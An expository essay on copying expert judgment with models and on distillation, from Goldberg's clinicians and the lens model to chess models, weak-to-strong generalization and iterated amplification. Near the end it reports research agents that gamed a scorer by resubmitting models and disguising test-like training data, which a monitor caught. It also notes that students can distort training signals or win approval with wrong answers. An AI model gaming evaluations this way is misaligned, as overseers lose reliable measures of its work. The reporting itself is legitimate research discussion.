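Goldberg used judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist looked at 11 scores from a personality test for each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. About half of the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis.

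Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the 11 scores had to be read together as a pattern. If they were right, a formula that just added up the scores should have been a very poor substitute for a clinician.

For each clinician, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings from the scores. These weights formed a copy of the clinician. He used the diagnoses only to compare the accuracy of the clinicians and their copies. The copy was more accurate for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians' ratings and 0.31 for the copies'. The average gain was small, and the largest was only 0.07, but no clinician beat their own copy by more than about 0.01.

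Goldberg also fitted each copy to some of the patients and compared it with its clinician on the rest. When fitted to a seventh of the patients, 23 of the 29 copies still outperformed their clinicians. When fitted to a tenth, or 86 patients, 21 did.

The usual explanation for why a model can outperform the clinician it copies is the clinician's inconsistency, which also lowers clinicians' accuracy when they are compared with other formulas. Unlike the model, a clinician "has his days", as Goldberg put it, when he is tired, bored or distracted. Kahneman and Klein call this noise in human judgment the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

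### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964 shows how much a copy gains and what it loses. It belongs to the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judge sees the outcome only through cues, as if through a lens. To use it, one fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One sum predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the expert's judgments. The equation has five terms:

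- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that predicts them best.
- $R_s$ is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that reproduces them best.
- $G$ is the match between the two weighted sums, the correlation between their predictions.
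- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave out, meaning the part of the outcomes that one sum misses and the part of the judgments that the other misses.

They are related by

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any expert and any set of cases. Regression splits both the outcomes and the judgments into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with any such sum. An expert can therefore be right in only two ways. The expert's weighted sum can resemble the one for the outcomes, which $G R_e R_s$ measures, or the two remainders can be correlated, which the term with $C$ measures.

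The copy consists of the expert's weighted sum and nothing else, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. The difference between copy and expert is

$$\Delta = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Suppose $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.8$ and $C = 0$. The expert scores $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.43$ and the copy scores $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. If the expert also notices something that the weighted sum leaves out, so that $C = 0.3$, the expert's score rises by $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.14$ to 0.58, which is higher than the copy's unchanged 0.54. With these values of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$, the two are equally good when $C$ is about 0.23.

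Copying doesn't change $G$. If an expert gives the facts the wrong weights, the copy learns those weights and applies them every time. If $G$ were −0.3 in the first example, the expert would score −0.14 and the copy −0.18, so the copy would be slightly worse than the expert.

For Goldberg's average clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The copy therefore gained about 0.07 by being consistent and lost about 0.05 by leaving out whatever the clinicians knew beyond the weighted sum. The clinicians were partly right about patterns, because they did see something in the test results that adding up the scores would miss, but this improved their accuracy slightly less than their inconsistency reduced it.

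"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for $R_s$, because $R_s$ measures only how well a weighted sum reproduces the judgments. A clinician who applied a complex rule about patterns the same way every time would also have a low $R_s$. If the rule was worthless, the copy would be more accurate than he was, even though his judgments contained no noise. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is therefore probably right, but it is not the only one. To separate noise from useless rules, researchers would have to show the clinicians the same test results twice.

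### Skill that the copy drops

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, applied the equation to 78 papers covering 259 task environments and nearly 320,000 judgments. Their averages were:

| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judges, $r_a$ | 0.55 |
| Match, $G$ | 0.81 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 |
| Agreement of the remainders, $C$ | 0.05 |
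| Accuracy of the copies, $G R_e$ | 0.64 |

(These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ a little.)

The copies did better by about 0.09 on average, but the gain was 0.11 for copies of novices, 0.05 for copies of people with some training and only 0.01 for copies of experts. Experts had an average $C$ of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise lets people use information in ways that a weighted sum can't capture.

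The averages probably make the copies look better than they are. Many experiments didn't report $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those. This was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the outcomes, but it gave the judges in those experiments no chance to show any further skill. Four-fifths of the environments came from laboratories. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the copies' accuracy from the equation, and they acknowledge that a proper test would use new cases.

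*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which the judges received feedback. Copies still did better than judges overall. However, the analysis found no clear evidence that the gain depended on expertise, so the small gain for experts in the earlier analysis may have had other causes. The experts in that earlier analysis also faced less predictable outcomes than the novices did.

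Copies did much worse than people in a few of the studies. When clinicians estimated patients' IQ from scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, the copies' correlations with the true IQ were 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians'. For students doing the same task, the gap was 0.19. The clinicians may have combined the scores in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce, but each judged only 30 patients, using ten cues, so the figures are rough. Copies of polygraph examiners, who judged whether people were telling the truth about a theft, did slightly worse than the examiners.

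A copy also misses any cue that its maker didn't record. In some of the studies Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, judges received the cues as numbers, and copying raised accuracy by 0.10. In others, judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and the gain was half as large. $C$ was also higher in this second group, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had left out. Similarly, a model trained on hospital charts to copy a neonatal nurse would miss the colour of the infant's skin if nobody had written it down.

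Even a recorded cue may be in a form that the copy can't use well. In 1976, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick the 30 firms out of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their copies 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their own copy. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the copies again. After that, 72 per cent of the copies beat their officers. Both analyses used the same judgments and firms, so the officers' apparent advantage came largely from how the ratios were entered into the formula.

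### Mistakes that the copy keeps

The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, had already pointed out the main weakness of copying, which is that the copy reproduces any misconception the judges share about how much a piece of information matters. Fitting one formula to several judges removes the errors unique to each judge but not the ones they have in common.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes bootstrapping in almost modern terms, saying that a linear model "distills underlying policy" from a person's variable behaviour. To test how good that policy was, he and a colleague, Corrigan, took several studies and gave the cues random weights 10,000 times for each study, keeping only the sign right, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table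 shows correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Copies | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
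| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In all five studies, the copies did better than the judges, and equal weights did better than the copies. Random weights did about as well as the copies or better in four of the five. The copies of the admissions committee, in the fourth row, did much worse than random weights. (The judges' 0.19 there comes from only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.) The committee's weights apparently reflected poor ideas about which applicants would succeed, and copying preserved those ideas.

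Random weights can perform this well because weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar answers when the weights have the same signs. If X and Y are two unrelated cues measured on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. So a copy can beat its expert without learning anything subtle from him. In most of these studies, it was enough to know which cues mattered and whether each was a good or bad sign, and to add them up consistently.

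Dawes thinks human expertise lies mainly in knowing what to look for. He cites a study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the patients' survival could predict survival from the features the same doctors had coded.

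Copying the pathologists' overall ratings would not have helped; Kaufmann and Wittmann list the gain as −0.01. The doctors' useful knowledge was in the features they chose and coded, and it was missing from their final ratings. The student in iterated amplification likewise trains only on final answers. If the team producing those answers were good at finding relevant facts but bad at combining them, a student that copied the answers would learn to combine facts badly. It would do better to learn from the facts and the outcomes, where someone had recorded the outcomes.

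### Copying a panel

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians for each patient. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical clinician's 0.28 and the typical copy's 0.31. But his copy of the average reached only 0.33.

This fits the equation, because averaging had already cancelled most of the clinicians' individual variation and raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89. A copy could gain only about 0.04 from consistency, while it lost about 0.05 by dropping what the clinicians knew beyond the weighted sum. In general, the less noise remains in a target, the less a student can gain by copying it, and the more likely the student is to end up less accurate than the target.

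That matters for distillation, because a careful target may well consult several models or people and combine their answers. The student would then usually be a cheaper and slightly worse version of the target. This can still be worthwhile, because using the panel requires 29 clinicians to judge every patient, while its copy costs almost nothing to use and is still better than the typical clinician.

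A panel of models may also cancel less error than 29 clinicians do. The clinicians had varied training and experience, so some of their mistakes cancelled out. Ten copies of the same network have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

Copying the best expert would be better still. The best single clinician scored 0.39 and the best copy 0.43, close to the 0.46 that the best possible weights achieved. But Goldberg could identify the best clinician and the best copy only because he had the diagnoses, and he found no other reliable sign of a good judge to copy. Consistency had no relation to accuracy. Agreement with the panel was a safe guide but not a very useful one, because copies of clinicians who agreed with the panel were only about as accurate as the panel. Copies of clinicians who disagreed with it were either much better or much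 worse.

### Chess players and their student

A network can represent far more than a weighted sum of 11 scores, so it should lose less of an expert's skill. For the same reason, it can learn the expert's errors, including random ones.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a network can outplay the people it learned from. They trained small language models on records of human games from Lichess, a chess website. The models learned to predict what came next in text that gave only the moves and result of each game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and a third from those up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against a chess engine to establish its own rating.

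The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. On the usual scale, a player rated 1,500 should take roughly 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1,000. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The models outplayed the people they were trained to copy only when a setting called temperature was low. The model assigns a probability to each possible move, and temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the people did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

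Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this has to be so. Suppose that $k$ players contribute equally to the training data in every kind of position. A model that imitates the mixture perfectly then earns the average of their rewards,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is player $i$'s way of choosing moves and $\bar f$ is the mixture. An average can't exceed the best of the numbers that go into it. At a low temperature, however, the model in effect takes a vote among the players and plays the winning move.

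Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad ones. A model trained to copy these players plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near 0, even though most of the players it copies chose a bad move. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small share of positions, which fits their idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

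Voting can also make things worse. If 40 per cent of players find the best move but 45 per cent make the same mistake, a model trained on their moves will make that mistake 45 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to near 0 removes the scattered errors, but the model then makes the common mistake nearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues' result therefore holds only if the move that wins the vote is better, on average, than the best player's own choice. They prove that a model can surpass its teachers in two idealised cases: a single expert whose only mistakes are completely random, and several experts who are each reliable on different kinds of problem and guess at random on the rest. Real players' mistakes are not random, but amateurs' mistakes seem varied enough for the vote to help.

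The paper attributes the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. This is plausible, since better players make fewer careless errors for a vote to remove. But none of the models rose much above a rating of 1,500, so it may also be that a small network that isn't shown the board couldn't get much further, whichever players it learned from.

Goldberg's regression formulas predict the average rating that a clinician would give to a set of scores, so they leave out the errors he makes on bad days without needing a setting to do so. A network trained to imitate his whole range of answers learns those errors too, so its user has to choose a way of picking answers that leaves them out.

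### Weaker teachers, stronger students

Burns and colleagues posed a related problem in 2023 under the name of weak-to-strong generalization. If models become more capable than people, people will have to train them with labels that are sometimes wrong. To study this in advance, researchers let a small model play the part of the people and train a larger one on its answers. They then measure how much of the gap between the two the larger model closes:

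$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 60 per cent of the gap.

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) made the test harder by training the weak models only on easy questions and then having them label difficult ones. A single weak teacher often gives biased or inconsistent labels, so they combined several, with each new teacher's training focused on what the earlier ones had got wrong. On new questions of the familiar kind, this raised the combined teachers' accuracy by up to 4 per cent and the student's by up to 3.2 per cent. On harder or unfamiliar questions, the best gains were 6 per cent for the teachers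 and about 2.3 per cent for the student, so the teachers' improvement didn't fully carry over to the student.

How far a student can surpass its teacher depends on how the teacher's errors are distributed, and teachers with the same accuracy can differ in this. Suppose a teacher labels yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are random, a student with enough examples can learn to give each kind of question its more common label and be right every time. If the teacher's mistakes are instead all on one recognisable kind of question, which it always gets wrong and which makes up 30 per cent of the total, the student will learn the same mistakes and also be right only 70 per cent of the time.

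The student that is always right agrees with its teacher on only 70 per cent of the questions, while the student that has learned the teacher's mistakes agrees on all of them. A developer who had no correct answers to check against, and so chose the student with the higher agreement, would choose the worse one.

Real errors usually lie somewhere between these extremes. A stronger student may avoid some of its teacher's systematic mistakes if it learned better answers in earlier training. But it can also better recognise the kinds of question the teacher gets wrong, and so copy those mistakes exactly. Combining teachers helps only where they make different mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues push each new teacher towards the questions the others got wrong, but they can do this only on the easy questions, where they have the correct answers. On the hard questions, all the teachers may still make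 the same mistake.

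## What must hold of a process before its answers are worth distilling?

Kahneman and Klein's validity condition concerns the relationship between the cues a person can observe and the outcome. A student model is trained on questions and the target's answers, not on outcomes, so its accuracy depends on two relationships. A quick pass over the question has to be enough to predict the target's answer, and that answer has to correspond to the truth.

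A network might be trained to give in a second the diagnosis that a panel of specialists reaches after an hour with a patient's file. If the specialists also telephone the patient's family, some of their diagnoses depend on facts that aren't in the file, and the network can't learn to predict those diagnoses. If the specialists share an outdated belief about a disease, the network may predict their diagnoses perfectly and be wrong whenever they are.

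### A close copy of a poor judge

A standard formula from statistics combines the two relationships. Let S stand for the student's answers to a set of questions, T for the target's answers and Y for the true ones, all expressed as numbers. Then $r_{ST}$ measures how well the student imitates the target, $r_{TY}$ measures how accurate the target is, and $r_{SY}$ measures how accurate the student is. They are related by

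$$r_{SY} = r_{ST}\,r_{TY} + r_{SY\cdot T}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ST}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{TY}^2}.$$

The term $r_{SY\cdot T}$ is the correlation between the errors of two best-fitting straight lines, one predicting the student's answers from the target's and the other predicting the truth from the target's. The formula rearranges the definition of this term, so it holds for every student and target. If the student's answers contain no information about the truth beyond what the target's contain, the term is zero and the student's accuracy is $r_{ST}\,r_{TY}$.

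| | Imitation, $r_{ST}$ | Target's accuracy, $r_{TY}$ | Student's accuracy if it knows nothing more | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of a poor target | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.58 |
| Rough copy of a good target | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 to 0.98 |

The close copy is much worse than the other, and extra knowledge can't fix that. A student that stays so close to a poor target can rarely be right where the target is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.58.

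The ranges in the last column are wide because the partial correlation $r_{SY\cdot T}$ can be positive or negative. It was positive for Goldberg's copies of clinicians. On average, the copies correlated at 0.77 with the clinicians' ratings, and the ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses. If the partial correlation were zero, the copies would have correlated with the diagnoses at the product of those figures, 0.22, but they reached 0.31. The copies had no extra information and were only more consistent than the clinicians, so a positive value can just mean that a copy has dropped some of its target's noise.

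The term is negative when a student learns the target's mistakes better than its correct judgments. For example, the panel's false alarms might follow a simple pattern, such as flagging every patient over 80, while its correct alarms take careful thought. A student that learns the pattern but not the reasoning behind the correct alarms will do worse than 0.72, even though its imitation score is still 0.80.

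Correlation also ignores consistent errors. If a student overestimates the cost of every building project by half, its estimates correlate perfectly with the true costs, but a city that budgets by them will set aside too much money for every project.

### Wins, losses and nothing

In some kinds of distillation, feedback from the world corrects the answers the model learns to copy. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used one such method, expert iteration, to train a program to play the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A network suggests promising moves, and a slow search tries out lines of play that begin with them and picks the best move it finds. The network is then trained to pick that move without searching, which improves the next search.

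This is the same loop as iterated amplification, with a search in place of the person and the copies. But as with AlphaZero, the rules of the game determine the winner. If the search overrates a kind of position, it steers games into such positions and loses them, and the losses lower its estimate.

Iterated amplification has no such correction. If a person comparing designs for transit systems always forgets maintenance costs, the student learns to leave them out too. In the next round, the person consults copies of that student, which also don't mention maintenance. There is no lost game to reveal the mistake, and the student's training error falls as it gets better at making the same omission.

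The student's feedback measures only whether it matches the target. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, this feedback appears to be very good, because it is immediate, unequivocal and as plentiful as the developer will pay for. The student can therefore have ideal conditions for learning to reproduce the target's answers without any opportunity to learn whether those answers are right.

### Five puzzles

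The 2018 experiments tested whether this loop can work without an external objective. Christiano and colleagues chose five tasks with exact answers:

- following a fixed shuffle of 64 items for up to 63 steps;
- finding the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another;
- adding up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern;
- finding the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links;
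- finding the root of the tree to which a point belongs.

In the shuffle task, each item points to another, and the question might be where you end up 20 steps after item 7. A program stood in for the person, H. It asked the model, X, where 10 steps from item 7 leads. If X replied "item 31", the program asked where 10 steps from item 31 leads, and X's second reply was the answer. X then trained to answer the 20-step question directly.

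Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the true answers. X learned all five tasks by amplification, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Amplification also saved expert effort. Ordinary training took tens of millions of examples, while amplification called the program that split up the questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, and used H′, the model that stands in for H, for the rest.

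These results show that the process can remain stable when a student learns from a changing target, which wasn't obvious beforehand. To raise the difficulty, the team enlarged the puzzles whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of its target's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

Agreement was a safe guide here because the program had sources of correct information other than X. A programmer had written it to split each question correctly. When a question was too simple to split, such as where a single step leads, the program got the right answer directly from the puzzle. For the route-finding task, it also checked whether X's suggested next point was adjacent to the starting point, and returned a question mark if the replies made no sense. The target could therefore be wrong only if X made an error on an easier question. A person judging transit designs has none of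 these advantages.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave this untested, along with other questions such as whether a model could learn people's messier ways of splitting up a question. They chose puzzles for which true answers were available, although the method is meant for tasks where none are. Their student learned by copying answers, but they suspect that many important uses would involve learning a reward from the target's judgments and training the student to maximise it. The puzzles also came with a range of training questions, which a designer would otherwise have to construct.

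### Conditions on a target

These points and Kahneman and Klein's analysis together suggest five conditions that a process should meet before anyone trains a network on its answers. Only some have a direct source. The right-hand column gives the closest of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing human judgment with an algorithm.

| Condition on the target | Basis | Nearest condition for an algorithm |
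|---|---|---|
| A quick pass over the question can predict its answers | Inferred from the need for valid cues | Confidence that the list of variables is adequate |
| Its answers track the truth | Inferred from the correlation formula | A reliable and measurable criterion |
| The training questions cover the later ones, including subquestions | Stated by Christiano and colleagues | A body of similar cases |
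| The student can't distort the signal it learns from | Inferred from cases of misleading feedback | None |
| The world hasn't changed since training | Stated by Kahneman and Klein for algorithms, inferred for networks | A low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete |

Kahneman and Klein's criterion is the outcome itself, such as whether a borrower repaid. Distillation replaces that outcome with the target's answer, which is measurable and may be reliable in the sense that the target gives it every time. The answer can still be wrong, so a developer could satisfy the wording of the condition for an algorithm and still have a bad target.

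Training must cover the subquestions as well as the final questions, because the process being distilled uses copies of the model. Suppose a team wants a model to judge whole transit designs and trains it only on questions about whole designs. The person whose answers it learns to copy asks copies of the model about bus capacity and interest rates. The model has never trained on those topics, so its replies will be poor, and so will the answers built on them. Hogarth's work on matching the setting where people learn with the setting where they judge gives a more general reason for this coverage.

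A loan formula can't change the repayment records that a bank fits it to, which is probably why Kahneman and Klein needed no condition about distortion. A student in iterated amplification can affect its training data, because it supplies the subanswers used to produce its next training examples. Learning to copy one answer at a time gives it no incentive to exploit this. But Hubinger notes that a model whose objective includes the later effects of its replies might make them simpler and less useful, because a person who receives simple replies is easier to predict. Training for reward raises a similar problem, since a student can earn reward by giving answers that the target's judges approve of, like the models that learned to win approval with wrong answers.

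Kahneman and Klein also require that an algorithm's benefits justify its cost. Distillation meets this condition only if the student will answer enough questions. If the target costs \$10 a question, the student costs a cent, and training takes 20,000 of the target's answers, the developer spends \$200,000 on those answers and recovers it after about 20,000 further questions. A city that has to choose between two transit designs only once should use the target directly, because it would not recover the cost of training a student.

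### Easy to check, easy to train

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying a solution. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it helps people would take years.

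Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the check correlates closely with real quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality. He expects AI to solve every solvable task with these properties within a few years. He also points out that people can make a task easier to verify with preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

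A target is a kind of answer key. Once a developer has collected the answers, checking a student's answers against them is fast, works for millions of questions at a time and gives a graded score. Wei's argument therefore implies that students will easily learn to match their targets if the answers are learnable at all. Whether the key is right depends on the remaining two properties, which are harder to secure. The first is agreement about what is good, which isn't enough because a whole profession can agree and be mistaken. The second is a close correlation between the check and real quality, which is the same quantity as $r_{TY}$.

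As Christiano and colleagues say, with an external measure of quality, iterated amplification would not need a person to split up questions, because an AI could search for whatever predicted best. So the method is most useful where nobody can check the answers, which is also where it is hardest to find out whether the target is worth copying.

"Proportional" is too exact a word for Wei's evidence, which is mainly that researchers have solved most popular benchmarks and that these benchmarks are easy to check. Researchers also choose benchmarks because they are easy to check, so few benchmarks test AI on unverifiable tasks.

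### The people inside the target

The target in iterated amplification contains human judgments, because the human, H, decides what to ask, when to stop asking, and how to weigh the replies. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to each of those judgments, so H needs valid cues and a history of feedback on similar decisions. A planner may never have learned how a whole transit system turned out, because the results take decades to appear.

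Splitting the question helps if the pieces have better feedback than the whole. In Christiano and colleagues' example, one piece is finding out what comparable projects cost to build. Those projects are finished and their costs are on record, so cost estimators can learn from their mistakes. The same goes for how often trains break down. Other pieces are questions of value, such as how much noise and disruption the city should accept for a faster line, and no later event will show whether someone answered them correctly. For those, "the truth" can only mean something like what the city's people would conclude after long and careful thought.

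Even when the subanswers are sound, H still has to combine them well. The pathologists had good subanswers in their biopsy codes, but they combined them badly, so their prognoses weren't useful.

Paul Christiano, who has done most to develop the proposal, is hopeful because each round has to achieve so little. He and his colleagues compare H and the copies of X to a human organisation, and think H and the copies have the easier job. The copies only have to help at all, whereas an organisation has to be efficient. They can also take turns and read what earlier copies concluded, while staff have to work in parallel, and they have no careers or rivalries. Organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps. Christiano wants a system that tries to do what its users want and leaves them able to correct it, but he doesn't expect it to be free of mistakes.

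Hubinger writes that if the student learned perfectly, the process would end up behaving like an enormous tree of people, each consulting further people, with no machine judgment left in it. He therefore thinks its safety depends heavily on who those people are and how they answer. Arguably, so does its accuracy, because even a million people who have never had feedback on long-range political forecasts cannot make up for that lack by consulting one another.

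The computer scientist Wei Dai, who debated the proposal with Christiano, doubts that such a tree could do everything a person can. People sometimes think about a problem for months until a solution suddenly comes to them. They can't observe the process that produced it, so they can't divide that process among helpers. Translators also rely on knowledge that is hard to divide: they recognize at once that a phrase sounds wrong, and this knowledge is lost if each helper sees only a word or two.

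Dai concluded that small pieces are safer, because a person who sees very little is harder to mislead, but that they lose much of what makes people good at the task. Large pieces keep that skill, along with its hidden errors. He also worried that developers might be tempted to use a method that looked reasonably safe before anyone had a theory of what happens to its errors over many rounds.

Christiano replies to the point about insight that the tree can learn to search. It begins with problems small enough to solve by trying everything, the student learns which attempts are worth making, and the next round uses that knowledge to search further. Game-playing programs learn good moves this way without anyone explaining where they come from. He accepts that copying expertise people can't explain is a separate problem that may have no clean solution.

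A word puzzle that Kahneman and Klein describe for another purpose helps show how far this reply holds. People are asked for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few think of "sky", but everyone recognises it as correct. A tree of people could solve this without any insight. One person lists common words, and others check each against the three given words until "sky" fits them all. The student then learns which words are worth trying first.

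A nurse's feeling that an infant is falling ill is different, because recognising the right answer takes the same skill as finding it. An untrained helper could not check a list of possible diagnoses against the infant's appearance. If the nurse is part of the process being copied, H can ask her and use her hunch as it is. The hunch is then as trustworthy as her experience makes it, and splitting the question into parts adds nothing. Christiano's hope is therefore strongest for problems whose solutions are easy to recognise, which are also the problems where Wei expects AI to do well with or without amplification.

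### Ten subanswers

An answer built from many parts can fail in many places. If H needs ten subanswers, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and one error spoils the result, then H is right in

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60 per cent of cases. H could put each subquestion to three copies and take the majority reply. A majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, so its reliability is $0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.993$, and ten such votes are all right about 93 per cent of the time.

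That improvement depends on the three copies making independent mistakes, but copies of one network are likely to make the same ones. Suppose all three copies get the same 4 per cent of subquestions wrong, and their other errors are independent and just common enough to leave each copy right 95 per cent of the time. Voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so each vote is right 96 per cent of the time. Tripling the computation spent on subanswers therefore raises H's accuracy only from 60 to 66 per cent.

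Independence between errors on different subquestions has the opposite effect, making H less accurate. The 60 per cent figure holds if errors on the ten subquestions are independent, so that many answers contain exactly one error. If a copy that got one subquestion wrong always got all ten wrong, H would be right 95 per cent of the time. Real errors are likely to fall between these cases, and a developer would have to measure them.

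Errors also build up from round to round, because each round's subanswers come from the previous round's student. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the shuffle task. The student was always less accurate than its target, and the target was slightly less accurate on each level of difficulty than the student was on the level below. The losses were small because the student had nearly mastered the easier levels. But even a low error rate compounds. If each answer needs two answers from the level below, an answer five levels up depends on 32 answers at the bottom. If each of those is right 99 per cent of the time and there are no other errors, the top answer is right 72 per cent of the time. For the top answer to be right 95 per cent of the time, the bottom answers must be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

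Multiplying reliabilities is too pessimistic for some questions. When H adds up ten cost estimates of similar size, one error doesn't make the total useless. If each estimate is typically off by 20 per cent in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 6 per cent. If the copies all underestimate by 20 per cent, the total is also 20 per cent too low. So whether splitting up a question improves the answer depends on how H combines the parts and on whether the copies share their errors. The 2018 experiments can't establish either for real tasks.

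### Research with and without a score

In two studies from the summer of 2026, the same model succeeded on research it could check and failed on research it couldn't. Neither study trained a student on the results, but they help show what kind of slow process would make a good target.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, carried it out in about half an hour on one processor, and received a score from a separate program.

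The program scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then it took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test alone. This mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents work against a single test, the gains didn't carry over to others.

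When the agents' methods were scored on several tests, the top method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a further test that the agents had never heard of. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers had also proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score was partly due to luck.

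Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), and in 26 of those the agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a better score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. Other agents disguised training data that imitated the tests. The team reported no method produced by cheating, but a developer who distilled every high-scoring attempt without monitoring for cheating would have included some of it.

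Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a task without a score, which was to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed. An agent had six days and \$3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

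Both papers were rejected, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up their best ideas after tests too small to be informative. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5.

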